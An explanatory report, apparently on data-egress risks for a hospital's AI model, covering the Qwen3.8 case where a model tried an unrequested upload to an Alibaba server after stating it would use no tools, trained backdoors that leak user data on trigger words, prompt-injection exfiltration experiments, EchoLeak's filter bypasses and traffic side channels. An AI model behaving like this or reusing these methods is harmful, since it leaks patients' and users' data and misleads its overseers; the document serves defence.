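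Testing tools can depend on outside services that the assistant doesn't use when doctors work with it. Test suites rely on hosted graders, and they may also download benchmark questions as they run and post the scores to an outside dashboard, according to tianpan.co. If the hospital makes its test questions from real records, the grader receives patient data even though the assistant makes no outbound calls. The site also warns that a document database can use a hosted indexing service by default. That service would receive every document the hospital indexes and every question staff ask.

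The user's browser can also make outbound requests. Some versions of Gradio produced pages that loaded fonts and a script from outside servers. The doctor's browser makes those requests, so they don't show up in the log of the machine that runs Gradio. If the model's answer contains a link, the chat program may fetch the page to show a preview, even if the doctor doesn't click anything. Any patient details in the web address are sent with the request. An inspection therefore has to cover the computers where people read the answers as well as the servers that produce them.

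### The Qwen3.8 case

On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, which argues that switching to an open-weight model is not enough to keep an organisation's data in-house, although many organisations assume it is. Its example is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which users had downloaded more than three million times from Hugging Face since its release in August.

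The risk of outbound connections comes from the agent software around a model, which may run the model's text as a command or pass it to a tool that fetches web pages. The model cannot open a connection by itself.

Cohere ran the model as an agent on a Microsoft benchmark of security analysts' work. The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious files that an attacker downloads with curl, a common command for transferring data, and then runs. Instead, the model listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had and read its DNS settings. It then tried to upload a test string to a storage area on Alibaba's cloud in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no outbound network access. Just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

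Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that the behaviour occurred at a rate of fewer than one call in 100,000 across Cohere's tests. Cohere calculates that a service handling 10 million agent steps a week could still see up to 100 such calls. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule.

To study something so rare, Cohere used *prefilled completion*, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's output, here the first part of a curl command, and the model continues it. Cohere sampled hundreds of continuations for each starting text, and 23% to 36% of them contained an internal address from which programs on cloud machines can get temporary access keys. In another comparison, adding curl's option for saving a download to disk raised the share of continuations containing a web address from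 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist from 0.5% to 23%. The most frequent watchlist host was an Alibaba file proxy.

These figures measure what the model writes after somebody has started a download command for it, not how often it would start one itself. If both percentages count all continuations, most of the 46-fold rise from 0.5% to 23% came from the model writing web addresses more often. The added option only doubled the share of those addresses that were on the watchlist, from about one in eight to one in four.

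Cornelißen (2026) collects several other objections in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*. Cohere published only one full record of the behaviour, and it ends before the result of the upload. Cohere's reproduction script generates text without running any commands. The 64 addresses the model produced included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and obvious placeholders. The news site VentureBeat looked for the Beijing storage area and found nothing, although the area might have existed at the time of the test. In response to the complaint about prefilling, Cohere says the original upload attempt happened without it.

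Users had already seen related behaviour on their own machines. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* gathers three reports:

- In August, a user of the smaller Qwen3.8-27B found that it had requested Alibaba storage addresses 16 times in one session, instead of the documentation page it had named.
- The author of a blocking tool recorded 367 invented addresses from a compressed copy of Flash-Next.
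- An agent project logged 11 requests to similar addresses, made by a model that it did not identify. One request included a short fragment of the page the agent was working on. Alibaba's server replied with an error message, which the model treated as part of its own work.

The last report is the only one of the three in which InsiderLLM found working material leaving a machine. The amount was tiny, and the author found no secrets in any of the 11 addresses. The requests still matter because they reached the internet. Whoever controls the host learns the sender's network address and the time of each request, and could one day reply with something other than an error.

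### Residue or implant?

Cohere offers two explanations and says it can't choose between them. The addresses may be left over from training, if Alibaba trained the model on records of agents working inside its own systems, where saving a file meant sending it through an address of this form. Or someone may have deliberately built the model to contact Alibaba.

Several details suggest that the invented addresses are training residue. They contain dates and request numbers, as a log would. Many include the word "routify", which Alibaba's own coding software uses as the name of a gateway that directs requests to models. However, the file proxy has a different host name from the gateway, and InsiderLLM found nothing public that connects them. Models also invent names in other settings. InsiderLLM cites a study of 16 code-writing models in which, on average, at least 5.2% of the packages named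 by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist.

After Cohere's post, two companies made the comparison with other models that critics had asked for. Zenity, a security company, repeated the prefilling method and found the Alibaba address in 253 of 31,000 continuations from Qwen3.8-27B, and in none from two Qwen3.6 models. Vals AI, which evaluates models, searched its old test records and found the requests in three Qwen3.8 models but not in the 3.7 versions. The dates in the addresses fell when the 3.8 models may have been in training. These findings suggest that something changed in the training of the 3.8 generation, though a deliberate change would also fit the evidence.

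The newsletter forumai reported a test with a different setup, in which its team blocked the network, gave Qwen3.8-27B a false "access refused" reply when it tried to fetch a page, and watched what it did next. The rates differ greatly between tests.

| Test | Behaviour counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's ordinary evaluation runs | Attempted upload or similar call | Under 0.001% of calls |
| Zenity's prefilled commands, Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba address in the continuation | 0.8% of continuations |
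| Forumai's runs after a false refusal, Qwen3.8-27B | Request to the Alibaba proxy | 14.5% of runs (74 of 512) |
| Cohere's prefilled download with the save option | Any host on the watchlist | 23% of continuations |

The rows measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. They show that the frequency depends heavily on what has just happened to the model, and that an inspector who tried only ordinary tasks would probably have seen nothing.

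In forumai's 74 runs, Alibaba never appeared in the model's reasoning, and the invented addresses contained no part of the address of the page it was trying to fetch. The same model also sent 47 requests to a public page-fetching service run by another company. These included the page's full address, and in 42 cases the service's name appeared in the model's reasoning before the request. The disputed requests therefore revealed less than the requests to the page-fetching service, which nobody had disputed. For a hospital, a page address containing a patient's diagnosis would be the more serious leak.

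Training residue seems the more likely explanation. A deliberate implant would presumably need a working destination and something worth sending, but Cohere recorded a test string being sent to a storage area that nobody could later find. The evidence can't exclude an implant, because a careful designer would make one rare and hard to trigger. Outsiders also can't examine the training data. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the data and methods for a sister model as undisclosed. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reported that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment, and the company had not answered two other news organisations by the next day.

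Cohere has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells models to governments, and in its post it asks them to set requirements for where models come from and offers its own as an alternative. BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source* describes the company's open release in a market where the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek are the most popular, so Cohere competes directly with Qwen. This is a good reason to doubt Cohere's framing and its choice of which model to investigate, but a weaker reason to doubt the basic observation, because users had reported the invented addresses two months earlier and teams with no obvious stake have reproduced them.

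The hospital doesn't need to determine intent, because cutting the agent's tools off from the network stops both residue and implants, provided somebody tests that the block works. Cornelißen points out that Cohere noticed the upload only because it could see blocked calls, and recommends logging both blocked and successful calls.

### What an inspection can miss

Detecting rare behaviour takes a long test. If a model makes an unwanted request with probability *p* on each call, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* calls is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At Cohere's upper figure of one in 100,000, a test of 10,000 calls has about a 10% chance of catching an unwanted request. A 95% chance takes about 300,000 calls, which is a month of normal use at the hospital's 5,000 questions a day and two model calls per question.

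Finding no uploads in a test doesn't rule out rare ones. One group reran the Qwen3.8 models in a sandbox and saw invented web addresses but no uploads in 170 runs. If 1.8% of runs led to an upload, a set of 170 runs would still include none about one time in twenty.

The formula also assumes that each call has the same chance of going wrong, but the Qwen tests show that this can be far from true. A request that happens only after a refusal won't appear in a test where every page loads. An implant that waited for a certain date or the name of a certain organisation could pass any number of ordinary tests. Reading the source code can reveal such a condition in normal software, but a model's weights can't be read in this way.

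A tool that scans only occasionally can miss even frequent connections. Canale and Soulis's detector runs once an hour, and in their tests about one scan in three detected an agent that worked intermittently. It also missed agents that ran briefly between scans and those inside a Linux environment on the Windows machine. A firewall that logs continuously avoids the gaps between scans, but it records only traffic that passes through it, so it misses traffic from a laptop on a doctor's home network.

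An inspection applies only to the versions and settings that somebody tested. A single environment variable can redirect many agents from a local model to a hosted one. Some analytics services can switch features on remotely, so a program can also begin making new calls without an update. The hospital would see the new calls only if it kept comparing the firewall log with its list after the assistant went into use.

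## Experiments: leaks through tools and replies that steer the model

An inspector has to wait for software to make an unwanted call, but experimenters can provoke one by planting hostile text or training a hidden behaviour into a model. They can then count how often data gets out and compare defences under the same conditions. For safety, they use invented secrets and run the attacker's server themselves.

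### Leaks that the answer doesn't show

When someone mentions a link in a chat, many assistants automatically fetch the page's title and description. The model reads this text, but the user may never see it. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the text contains a prompt injection.

The eBay team built an agent around Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that ran on their own machine, and placed an invented secret in the text the model could read. The user always asked the agent to summarise a page, which contained an instruction to make a web request that included the secret. A server recorded whatever arrived. The team put the instruction in four different parts of the page, sent the agent there directly or through redirects, and asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

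At least one request reached the server in 423 runs, or 88.1%. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, no requests reached it. In 95% of the successful attacks, the displayed answer gave no sign of the leak. If the hospital reviewed only its assistant's answers, it would miss nearly all such leaks, but the egress proxy's log would contain the requests.

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. Calculated from the paper's detailed results, the attack succeeded in 238 of 240 runs with whole secrets and 185 of 240 with split ones. The share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable secret data fell from 97% to 26%, so a filter that examines one request at a time would have much less to find. The exact size of this drop is doubtful because, for split secrets, the paper reports a lower figure for the first three requests together (16%) than for the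 first alone, which is impossible under its own definition.

The team then tried several defences against the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs each.

| Defence | Runs with an attempted leak | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| A rule in the model's instructions to ignore commands in web pages | 20 | 20 |
| Markers around web text that label it as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
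| Rule and markers together | 17 | 17 |
| Allowlist of permitted domains | 30 | 0 |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 7 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0 | 0 |

Instructions to the model reduced leaks from 20 to 17, a difference that could easily be chance. The allowlist stopped every attempt because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. This is the most convincing result in the table, although the test was easy because it sent the data to an obviously foreign domain. Lan and colleagues point out that a real attacker could use a hijacked page or an open redirect on a permitted site, which is another case of the transitive reach problem.

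The results for the other filters are weaker evidence. The address filter blocks any path that contains the word "collect", and the paper's sample attack uses that word. The last two rows are hard to explain, because a filter on outgoing requests shouldn't change how often the model tries to send one. The paper suggests that the model avoided random-looking values while the filter was on, but it doesn't describe how the model could have detected the filter. The team didn't test any filter on split secrets. The filter for random-looking values ignores anything of ten characters or fewer, so it would probably let short pieces through. An allowlist should stop them, since it checks only the destination.

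The set-up favoured the attacker. The secret was in plain view, the model had almost no security instructions, and it was a small model from 2024. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. They could also be less vulnerable, since developers now train models to resist injected instructions, and testing one model can't show which is true.

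### A local model with a hidden behaviour

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, study an attack built into the model itself. An attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it as a specialist assistant for some profession. People download it and run it on their own hardware. It works normally until a question contains certain everyday words from that profession, such as the name of a dementia drug. The model then reads what the system has stored about the user and hides it in a request that looks like an ordinary search for reference material. The request goes to the attacker's server, which sends back a useful reply.

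Zhang and Pei trained this behaviour, called a backdoor, into three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They tested each model in three fields: live streaming, care of people with Alzheimer's disease, and AI education. The backdoor worked on 94% to 99% of questions that contained the trigger words. When the trigger combined two or more words, the backdoor activated on at most 0.3% of 5,000 unrelated questions. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, fell by only 0.9%, so a hospital comparing models on such tests would see nothing wrong.

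If the hospital installed a model like this and one in a hundred of its 5,000 daily questions contained the trigger words, 50 questions a day would set off the backdoor and about 48 of those would leak data. Patient details would go out through the search tool even though the hospital used no hosted model and the weights never left its machine room.

The experiment doesn't settle the dispute over Qwen3.8, but it does show that a deliberate implant is practical.

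The attacker's replies can affect what the agent does next. If the server has a user's name but not their location, it can return a factual passage in which the answer depends on the region. The agent may then ask the user where they live. The passage can also repeat the trigger words, which sets off the backdoor again in the next turn even if the user doesn't mention them.

A reply can steer the model only if it reaches the model. Many systems rank search results and pass on only the highest-ranked, and some screen them for prompt injections. Zhang and Pei tested three kinds of reply against seven ranking models and two screening tools, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard.

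| Attacker's reply | Ranked in the top five | Also passed NeMo Guardrails | Also passed LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Facts plus an open request for personal details | 66.1% | 40.3% | 27.1% |
| Facts worded to hint at the missing details | 88.6% | 86.7% | 81.2% |

The screening tools caught many explicit instructions but few hints. They also checked only incoming text, and the first batch of data has already left by the time a reply arrives. A system that screens replies therefore needs a separate control on outgoing requests.

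The evidence for longer conversations is weaker. Zhang and Pei estimated how much a series of replies would extract by multiplying the success rates of the separate stages, rather than measuring it with real users. They estimated that five turns would yield about 7.8 of ten personal details from a fully cooperative user, but only 0.8 if each turn had a one-in-four chance of keeping the conversation and the trigger going. The 7.8 figure is uncertain, because the formula printed with it gives only about five to six and a half details when I put in the paper's own success rates.

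Keeping the weights on local hardware therefore doesn't achieve zero egress if the model's tools can still reach outside networks. Zhang and Pei recommend an allowlist for search tools, checks on what requests contain, and a rule that no single chain of actions may both read private memory and contact the network. They didn't test these measures.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

Encryption hides the text exchanged between the hospital and a hosted model, but not the size and timing of the messages. This matters for language models because most services stream their replies, sending each piece of text as soon as the model produces it.

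In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) tested how well an observer could reconstruct replies from message sizes. Several services sent one token per message, so the sizes revealed the number of characters in each token. The team trained a language model to turn these sequences of lengths back into sentences, using earlier replies from the same assistant as examples. For the opening segment of a reply, usually about a sentence, the model's guesses were very close to the real text 27% of the time and counted as successful 53% of the time. The success rate fell to 38% for whole replies and 28% for openings on topics outside the training material.

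The test for success was fairly loose. One guess counted even though it was about alcohol's effect on sleep and the real sentence was about its effect on the liver. An eavesdropper would have learned that the conversation concerned alcohol and health, but would have been wrong about the effect. Most of the companies the team contacted fixed the problem within a month. The main remedies were to add random padding or to send tokens in groups.

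Grouping tokens was not enough to hide a conversation's topic. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers to recognise a single topic, the legality of money laundering, from the sizes and timing of encrypted replies. They collected 10,000 conversations on this topic and 11,716 on others from each of 28 hosted models. The classifiers scored above 97% for 17 of the models. A score of 100% would mean ranking every money-laundering conversation above all the others.

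Real eavesdroppers would face far more irrelevant traffic. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a case with 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms. The data can't support that estimate. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on all 11,716 background conversations, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.6 in 10,000. At that rate, an observer who found 20% of the target conversations would get 13 false alarms for each correct one, so only about 7% of the alarms would be right. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about the projection.

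They also tested three countermeasures on versions of GPT-4o mini, one of the models that was hardest to protect.

| Countermeasure | Score without it | Score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding in each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Adding fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

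OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced protections between August and October 2025, after the team had collected its data. Some other providers declined to act or didn't reply. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the study, padding on Azure weakens the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk. The 92.9% score doesn't rule this out, because it comes from a test in which nearly half the conversations were on the target topic. GPT-4o on Azure scored 90% before the fix, yet its projected precision for rare topics was only about 1%. Microsoft's judgement is therefore plausible for an observer looking for one rare topic, but less so for one who watches the same person for months.

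Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, tried to recover entire conversations from network traffic. They looked at seven common ways of deploying a chat application and found full defences in only one. Their attacker first uses the same application as a normal customer and records many conversations along with the traffic they produce. A language model then reconstructs the victim's conversation from the recorded ones whose traffic matches most closely. The team reports recovering about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations.

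The medical result is less alarming than it sounds because the questions followed a fixed form. The recorded questions that the attacker picked as closest matches were already 94% similar to the victim's, and reconstruction added at most two percentage points. On legal questions, which varied more, reconstruction raised the similarity from 47% to between 54% and 58%. A hospital assistant with a standard questionnaire would be easy to imitate in this way, but a high average similarity may not show whether the attacker recovered the details that differ between patients.

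Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten small open-weight models on their own server. A classifier identified the model from the traffic 97.7% of the time. From the reply traffic alone, it identified which of six kinds of question was asked, such as coding or summarising, 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. When several agents worked together, traffic from just one was enough to identify which of ten tasks they were doing in 66% to 78% of cases. In all of these tests, the classifier chose from a fixed list.

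Techniques for speeding up models can leak information too. In speculative decoding, a server guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them, so the pattern in which a reply arrives depends on how predictable the text is. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study in which observers used this pattern to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. They were right 78% to 100% of the time when the model's output varied little. With more varied output, accuracy fell to 24% for one speculative decoding scheme but stayed near 100% for another.

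Pouryousef and colleagues assume the observer can tell where each exchange begins and ends. This would be harder at the hospital, because one server sends questions for 500 staff and many replies arrive at once. The hospital can also turn streaming off and receive each reply in one piece. But doctors would wait longer for the first words, and an observer would still see the reply's total size and the time it took.

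### Tracking data instead of blocking calls

An allowlist can still let secrets out through the services it permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows email, where a prompt injection can put confidential data into a plausible message. Another approach lets the agent use such services but tracks where each piece of data came from and where it may go. CaMeL and FIDES are two well-known systems that do this.

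CaMeL uses two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan. It would handle the apixaban question roughly as follows:

1. A planning model reads the doctor's question but no letters or web pages. It writes a short program that fetches the kidney results, searches for dosing guidance, extracts the recommended dose and shows an answer.
2. The interpreter runs this program and attaches tags to every value. The tags on the kidney results record that they came from the patient's record and must stay in the hospital.
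3. When the plan needs something from a web page, the interpreter gives the page to a second model that has no tools. This model returns a dose, which the interpreter tags as coming from the web.
4. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It allows a search for general apixaban guidance but refuses one that contains the patient's creatinine result.

Instructions hidden in the web page can make the second model return the wrong dose, but they can't add an email to the plan. Splitting a secret doesn't help the attacker either, because each piece keeps its tag. Lan and colleagues recommend tracking for this reason. The tags do the same job as the secrecy and integrity labels of the 1970s, but they apply to individual values, so an agent that reads a web page doesn't lose all its permissions at once.

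Tracking should also help if the planning model has a backdoor, because the interpreter still checks the calls. But the planning model writes the program, so a backdoored one could probe the checks for gaps.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one such gap in a formal study of agent designs. Suppose a plan fetches one public page if the patient's creatinine is above 1.5 and a different page if it isn't. Neither request contains patient data, so both pass the check, but whoever runs the website learns which side of 1.5 the result is on. Tags that follow data but ignore the choices made with it miss this leak. The study finds that FIDES enforces a standard with this weakness, and that CaMeL's designers argued from its design that it was secure but didn't prove it. Each choice reveals little information, but a program can make many of them, as with any permitted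 channel.

Closing the gap means tagging the choices as well, which makes the interpreter refuse more calls. In one simplified design in the same study, a CaMeL-style check with a fixed plan is secure only because it refuses every reply. Such a system fails at its job, so a security score means little without a score for completed tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, measures both.

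The hospital would face the same trade-off in its policy. The assistant originally searched for "apixaban dose age 84 creatinine 1.6". A strict policy would block that search, and the doctor would get general guidance instead of passages that fit the patient. A looser policy would allow the age and laboratory value, which would still leave the hospital. Someone has to make this decision for every tool and every kind of data, and revise it when the tools change.

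CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that features of that language make it hard to predict where data will go. To make the checks more thorough, *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before running it. Such a rule could forbid any outside request after the agent has opened a patient's record. This resembles the separation Zhang and Pei recommend, and it would be simpler to check than the contents of each request.

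### The choice of attackers and tasks

An experimental success rate applies only once an attack is under way. Every attacked run in *Silent Egress* included a hostile page, so the experiment can't show how often a doctor's search would return one, and nobody knows that rate. If it were one search in 10,000, and the hospital's assistant were as vulnerable as the test agent, 5,000 searches a day would produce about three leaks a week. At one in a million, they would produce between one and two a year.

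Experimenters also decide how hard the attacker tries. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* cites work in which attackers who adapted their methods to the defence got past twelve defences, most of whose developers had reported almost no successful attacks. The zeros in the table for *Silent Egress* are doubtful for the same reason where they depend on recognising suspicious text. The allowlist's zero is more reliable because a request to an unlisted domain fails however the attacker words it.

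The choice of tasks can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. A test agent that only summarises pages never needs to contact an unfamiliar site, so an allowlist doesn't hinder it, but a hospital assistant that searches medical literature would lose useful sources. The traffic studies could overstate the danger, because they gave their classifiers clean recordings and short lists of possible answers, which a real eavesdropper wouldn't have. A hospital can reduce both problems by repeating the tests on its own system, with invented patients, its usual questions and testers who know which defences are in place.

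## Incidents: hosted models, analytics, plugins and downloads

Incident reports describe leaks and intrusions at real companies, plus a few attacks that researchers demonstrated on live products. Cases from 2025 and 2026 cover all four of the hospital's dependencies. Attackers often stole keys, deceived an employee or published a malicious package, and the AI product mattered because of what it could reach. Few cases involved tricking a language model.

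### Chats that OpenAI had promised to delete

The best-documented hosted-model incident arose from a lawsuit, not an attack. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI over copyright, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered the company to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. She wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). The order covered temporary chats. It also covered what paying customers received through the API, the interface used by programs such as the hospital's assistant, according to Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* (2025).

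OpenAI limited its retention of API logs to 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them", so it could obey the order without breaking its promise. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to API customers on ordinary terms. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention.

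The preservation order excluded Enterprise chats, which OpenAI does store, but the court made this clear only on 27 May, two weeks after the order. Zero-retention customers were unaffected because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

If the hospital had used the API on ordinary terms, OpenAI's logs would normally have held at most 30 days of its questions, or 150,000 at 5,000 a day. The order applied for 136 days, from 13 May to 26 September, and up to 30 days of older logs already existed when it began. By the end, OpenAI could have held about 830,000 of the hospital's questions, many with excerpts from patient records. The hospital could not have deleted them, even though it was not a party to the lawsuit.

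In October, OpenAI and the publishers agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to continue saving the outputs of certain accounts. On 22 October it said that only a small legal and security team could open the stored data, and that it would not hand the data to anyone "at this time". According to The Decoder, OpenAI had offered to let the publishers examine 20 million chat logs, while the Times wanted all 120 million.

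A provider can therefore keep a promise to delete data only as far as the law where it operates allows. Zero retention worked well in this case because the order required OpenAI to preserve existing logs, not to create new ones. But if a zero-retention policy has exceptions that create logs, such as Anthropic's 30-day rule for its most capable models, a court can order the provider to preserve those logs.

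Running the model locally would have kept the hospital out of this dispute. A court could still order the hospital to preserve its own logs, but the hospital would receive the order directly and could contest it.

### Malware that took its orders through OpenAI

In July 2025, Microsoft's incident response team was investigating an intrusion at an organisation it has not named, where the attackers had been present for several months. The team found malware that received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom chatbots. Microsoft (2025) named it SesameOp. The attackers used an OpenAI account as a mailbox:

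1. The malware contacted OpenAI with an API key stored in its own code and asked for the list of assistants in the account.
2. Each assistant had a description field. "SLEEP" meant that the malware should wait, and "Payload" meant that a command was ready in a stored message.
3. The malware downloaded the message, deleted it from the account, decrypted the command and ran it.
4. It compressed and encrypted the result, posted it as a new message and created an assistant with the description "Result", so that the attackers knew to collect it.

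OpenAI and Microsoft found that the account had made only a limited number of API calls and had used no models, so there were no prompts or replies for safety checks to examine. OpenAI disabled the key and the account. Microsoft describes the case as misuse of a normal feature, not a vulnerability.

At a hospital that permits calls to OpenAI, an allowlist would have let the malware's traffic through, because it went to the same destination as a doctor's question. Forcing all traffic through a proxy would not have been enough either, since the malware used the computer's normal web proxy unless its settings named another one.

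Narrower rules would have worked better. The hospital could permit calls to OpenAI only from the application server, and a proxy that decrypts traffic could reject every API key except the hospital's. Microsoft's investigators found the malware by looking for Visual Studio developer tools that had loaded unusual libraries. They then published a query that counts the computers on which each program has connected to OpenAI. A developer tool with no reason to contact a model provider would stand out in the results.

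### An analytics company's copy of the customer list

OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to measure how people used the website where API customers manage their accounts. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. According to Apostol's *Mixpanel Breach Exposes Limited OpenAI API User Analytics Data*, the attack began with fraudulent text messages. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI announced the breach the next day.

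OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists the exposed fields: names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, referring websites, and user or organisation identifiers. The dataset contained no prompts, replies, passwords or API keys. OpenAI has not published the number of people affected. It stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers to expect convincing phishing messages.

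An engineer at the hospital would only have had to log in to OpenAI's website to manage the account for this leak to happen. Nothing in the hospital's own software would have caused it. The hospital had no dealings with Mixpanel, but Mixpanel was within its transitive reach because the hospital sends data to OpenAI, which passed some of it on. Web analytics usually runs in the visitor's browser, so blocking Mixpanel on the hospital's network might have reduced what Mixpanel collected, though few hospitals would have known to do that.

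The damage was limited because OpenAI had sent Mixpanel only account and browsing data. If the hospital had set its telemetry to include whole prompts, a similar breach of its own analytics service would expose patient records.

### Keys held by other companies

Plugins often need ongoing access to a customer's accounts, which they usually get through an OAuth token. The token is a stored key that lets one online service use a customer's account on another without the password, so anyone who steals it can use the account too.

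Drift is Salesloft's AI chatbot, which companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, the online service where they keep sales and support records. According to the investigation summary in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, attackers entered Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then reached Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens for its customers' connections.

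Between 8 and 18 August the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) judged that the attackers mainly wanted credentials, because they searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud access keys. The attackers also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

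The internet company Cloudflare (2025) reported that the attackers entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days studying how it was organised. On 17 August they copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs after Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August. The stolen text contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which customers had apparently pasted into support requests. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

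The stolen records went from Salesforce's computers to a server that the attackers used without crossing Cloudflare's network, so no firewall at Cloudflare could have recorded the transfer. Restricting the network addresses from which the token worked could have stopped the theft. Salesloft says that all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of addresses, and Cloudflare now recommends that companies restrict outside connections by address.

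Probably the most serious plugin case of 2026 happened in a similar way. An employee of Vercel, which hosts other companies' web applications, independently signed up for an AI office assistant that Context.ai offered to consumers. According to the security company Field Effect's summary of Context.ai's account, someone broke into Context.ai's Amazon cloud systems in March 2026, probably took some users' OAuth tokens, and appears to have used one to enter the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account.

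The attackers then moved into Vercel's internal systems and began listing customers' environment variables, the settings where applications commonly keep passwords and keys. Trend Micro considers these steps confirmed by the companies involved, but it is more cautious about two other claims. One customer said OpenAI had warned them about a leaked API key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's public notice, but Trend Micro found only one source for this. Nobody has verified a criminal group's claim to be selling Vercel's data.

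The case is serious because one employee's connection to an assistant let a breach at its maker reach the settings of Vercel's customers, who had never used Context.ai. Requiring approval before staff connect outside applications to their work accounts would have blocked that connection.

### Leaks through permitted services

In September 2025, a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, began stealing email. The package was an MCP server that let AI assistants send messages through Postmark, a commercial email service. Its first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every message to an address the developer controlled.

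The security company Koi discovered the change when its scanner flagged the new version's behaviour. The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed kept working and forwarding users' mail. Postmark said it had no connection with the package and that its own service was unaffected.

Koi estimated that 300 organisations were using the package and leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared, so a rate of 1,500 a week can't have lasted much more than a week. Some of those downloads were probably of harmless earlier versions, and automated tools may account for others.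 The number of victims could be much lower than 300.

An allowlist would not have helped, because the package was supposed to contact Postmark, and Postmark delivered the extra copy along with the original. The hospital could have prevented the extra copy by restricting recipients, for example by letting the assistant write only to the hospital's own addresses, or by staying on a version that somebody had already reviewed.

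EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker exploit a permitted service in a different way. Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this data by sending an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it might read the email as background material and follow the instructions hidden in it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack overcame each obstacle.

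| Obstacle | How the attack overcame it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that detects injected instructions | The email read like an ordinary business request to a person |
| A filter that removes outside links from answers | The answer used a second way of writing links, which the filter missed |
| The user has to click a link before data leaves | The address belonged to an image, which the chat program loaded automatically |
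| An allowlist of sites that images may come from | The image address pointed to a Microsoft Teams service, which then fetched the attacker's address |

The attacker's URL contained the stolen data, so fetching the image sent the data to the attacker. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email itself, so the employee saw little more than what looked like a broken image. The Teams service worked much like the open redirects that Lan and colleagues later warned about.

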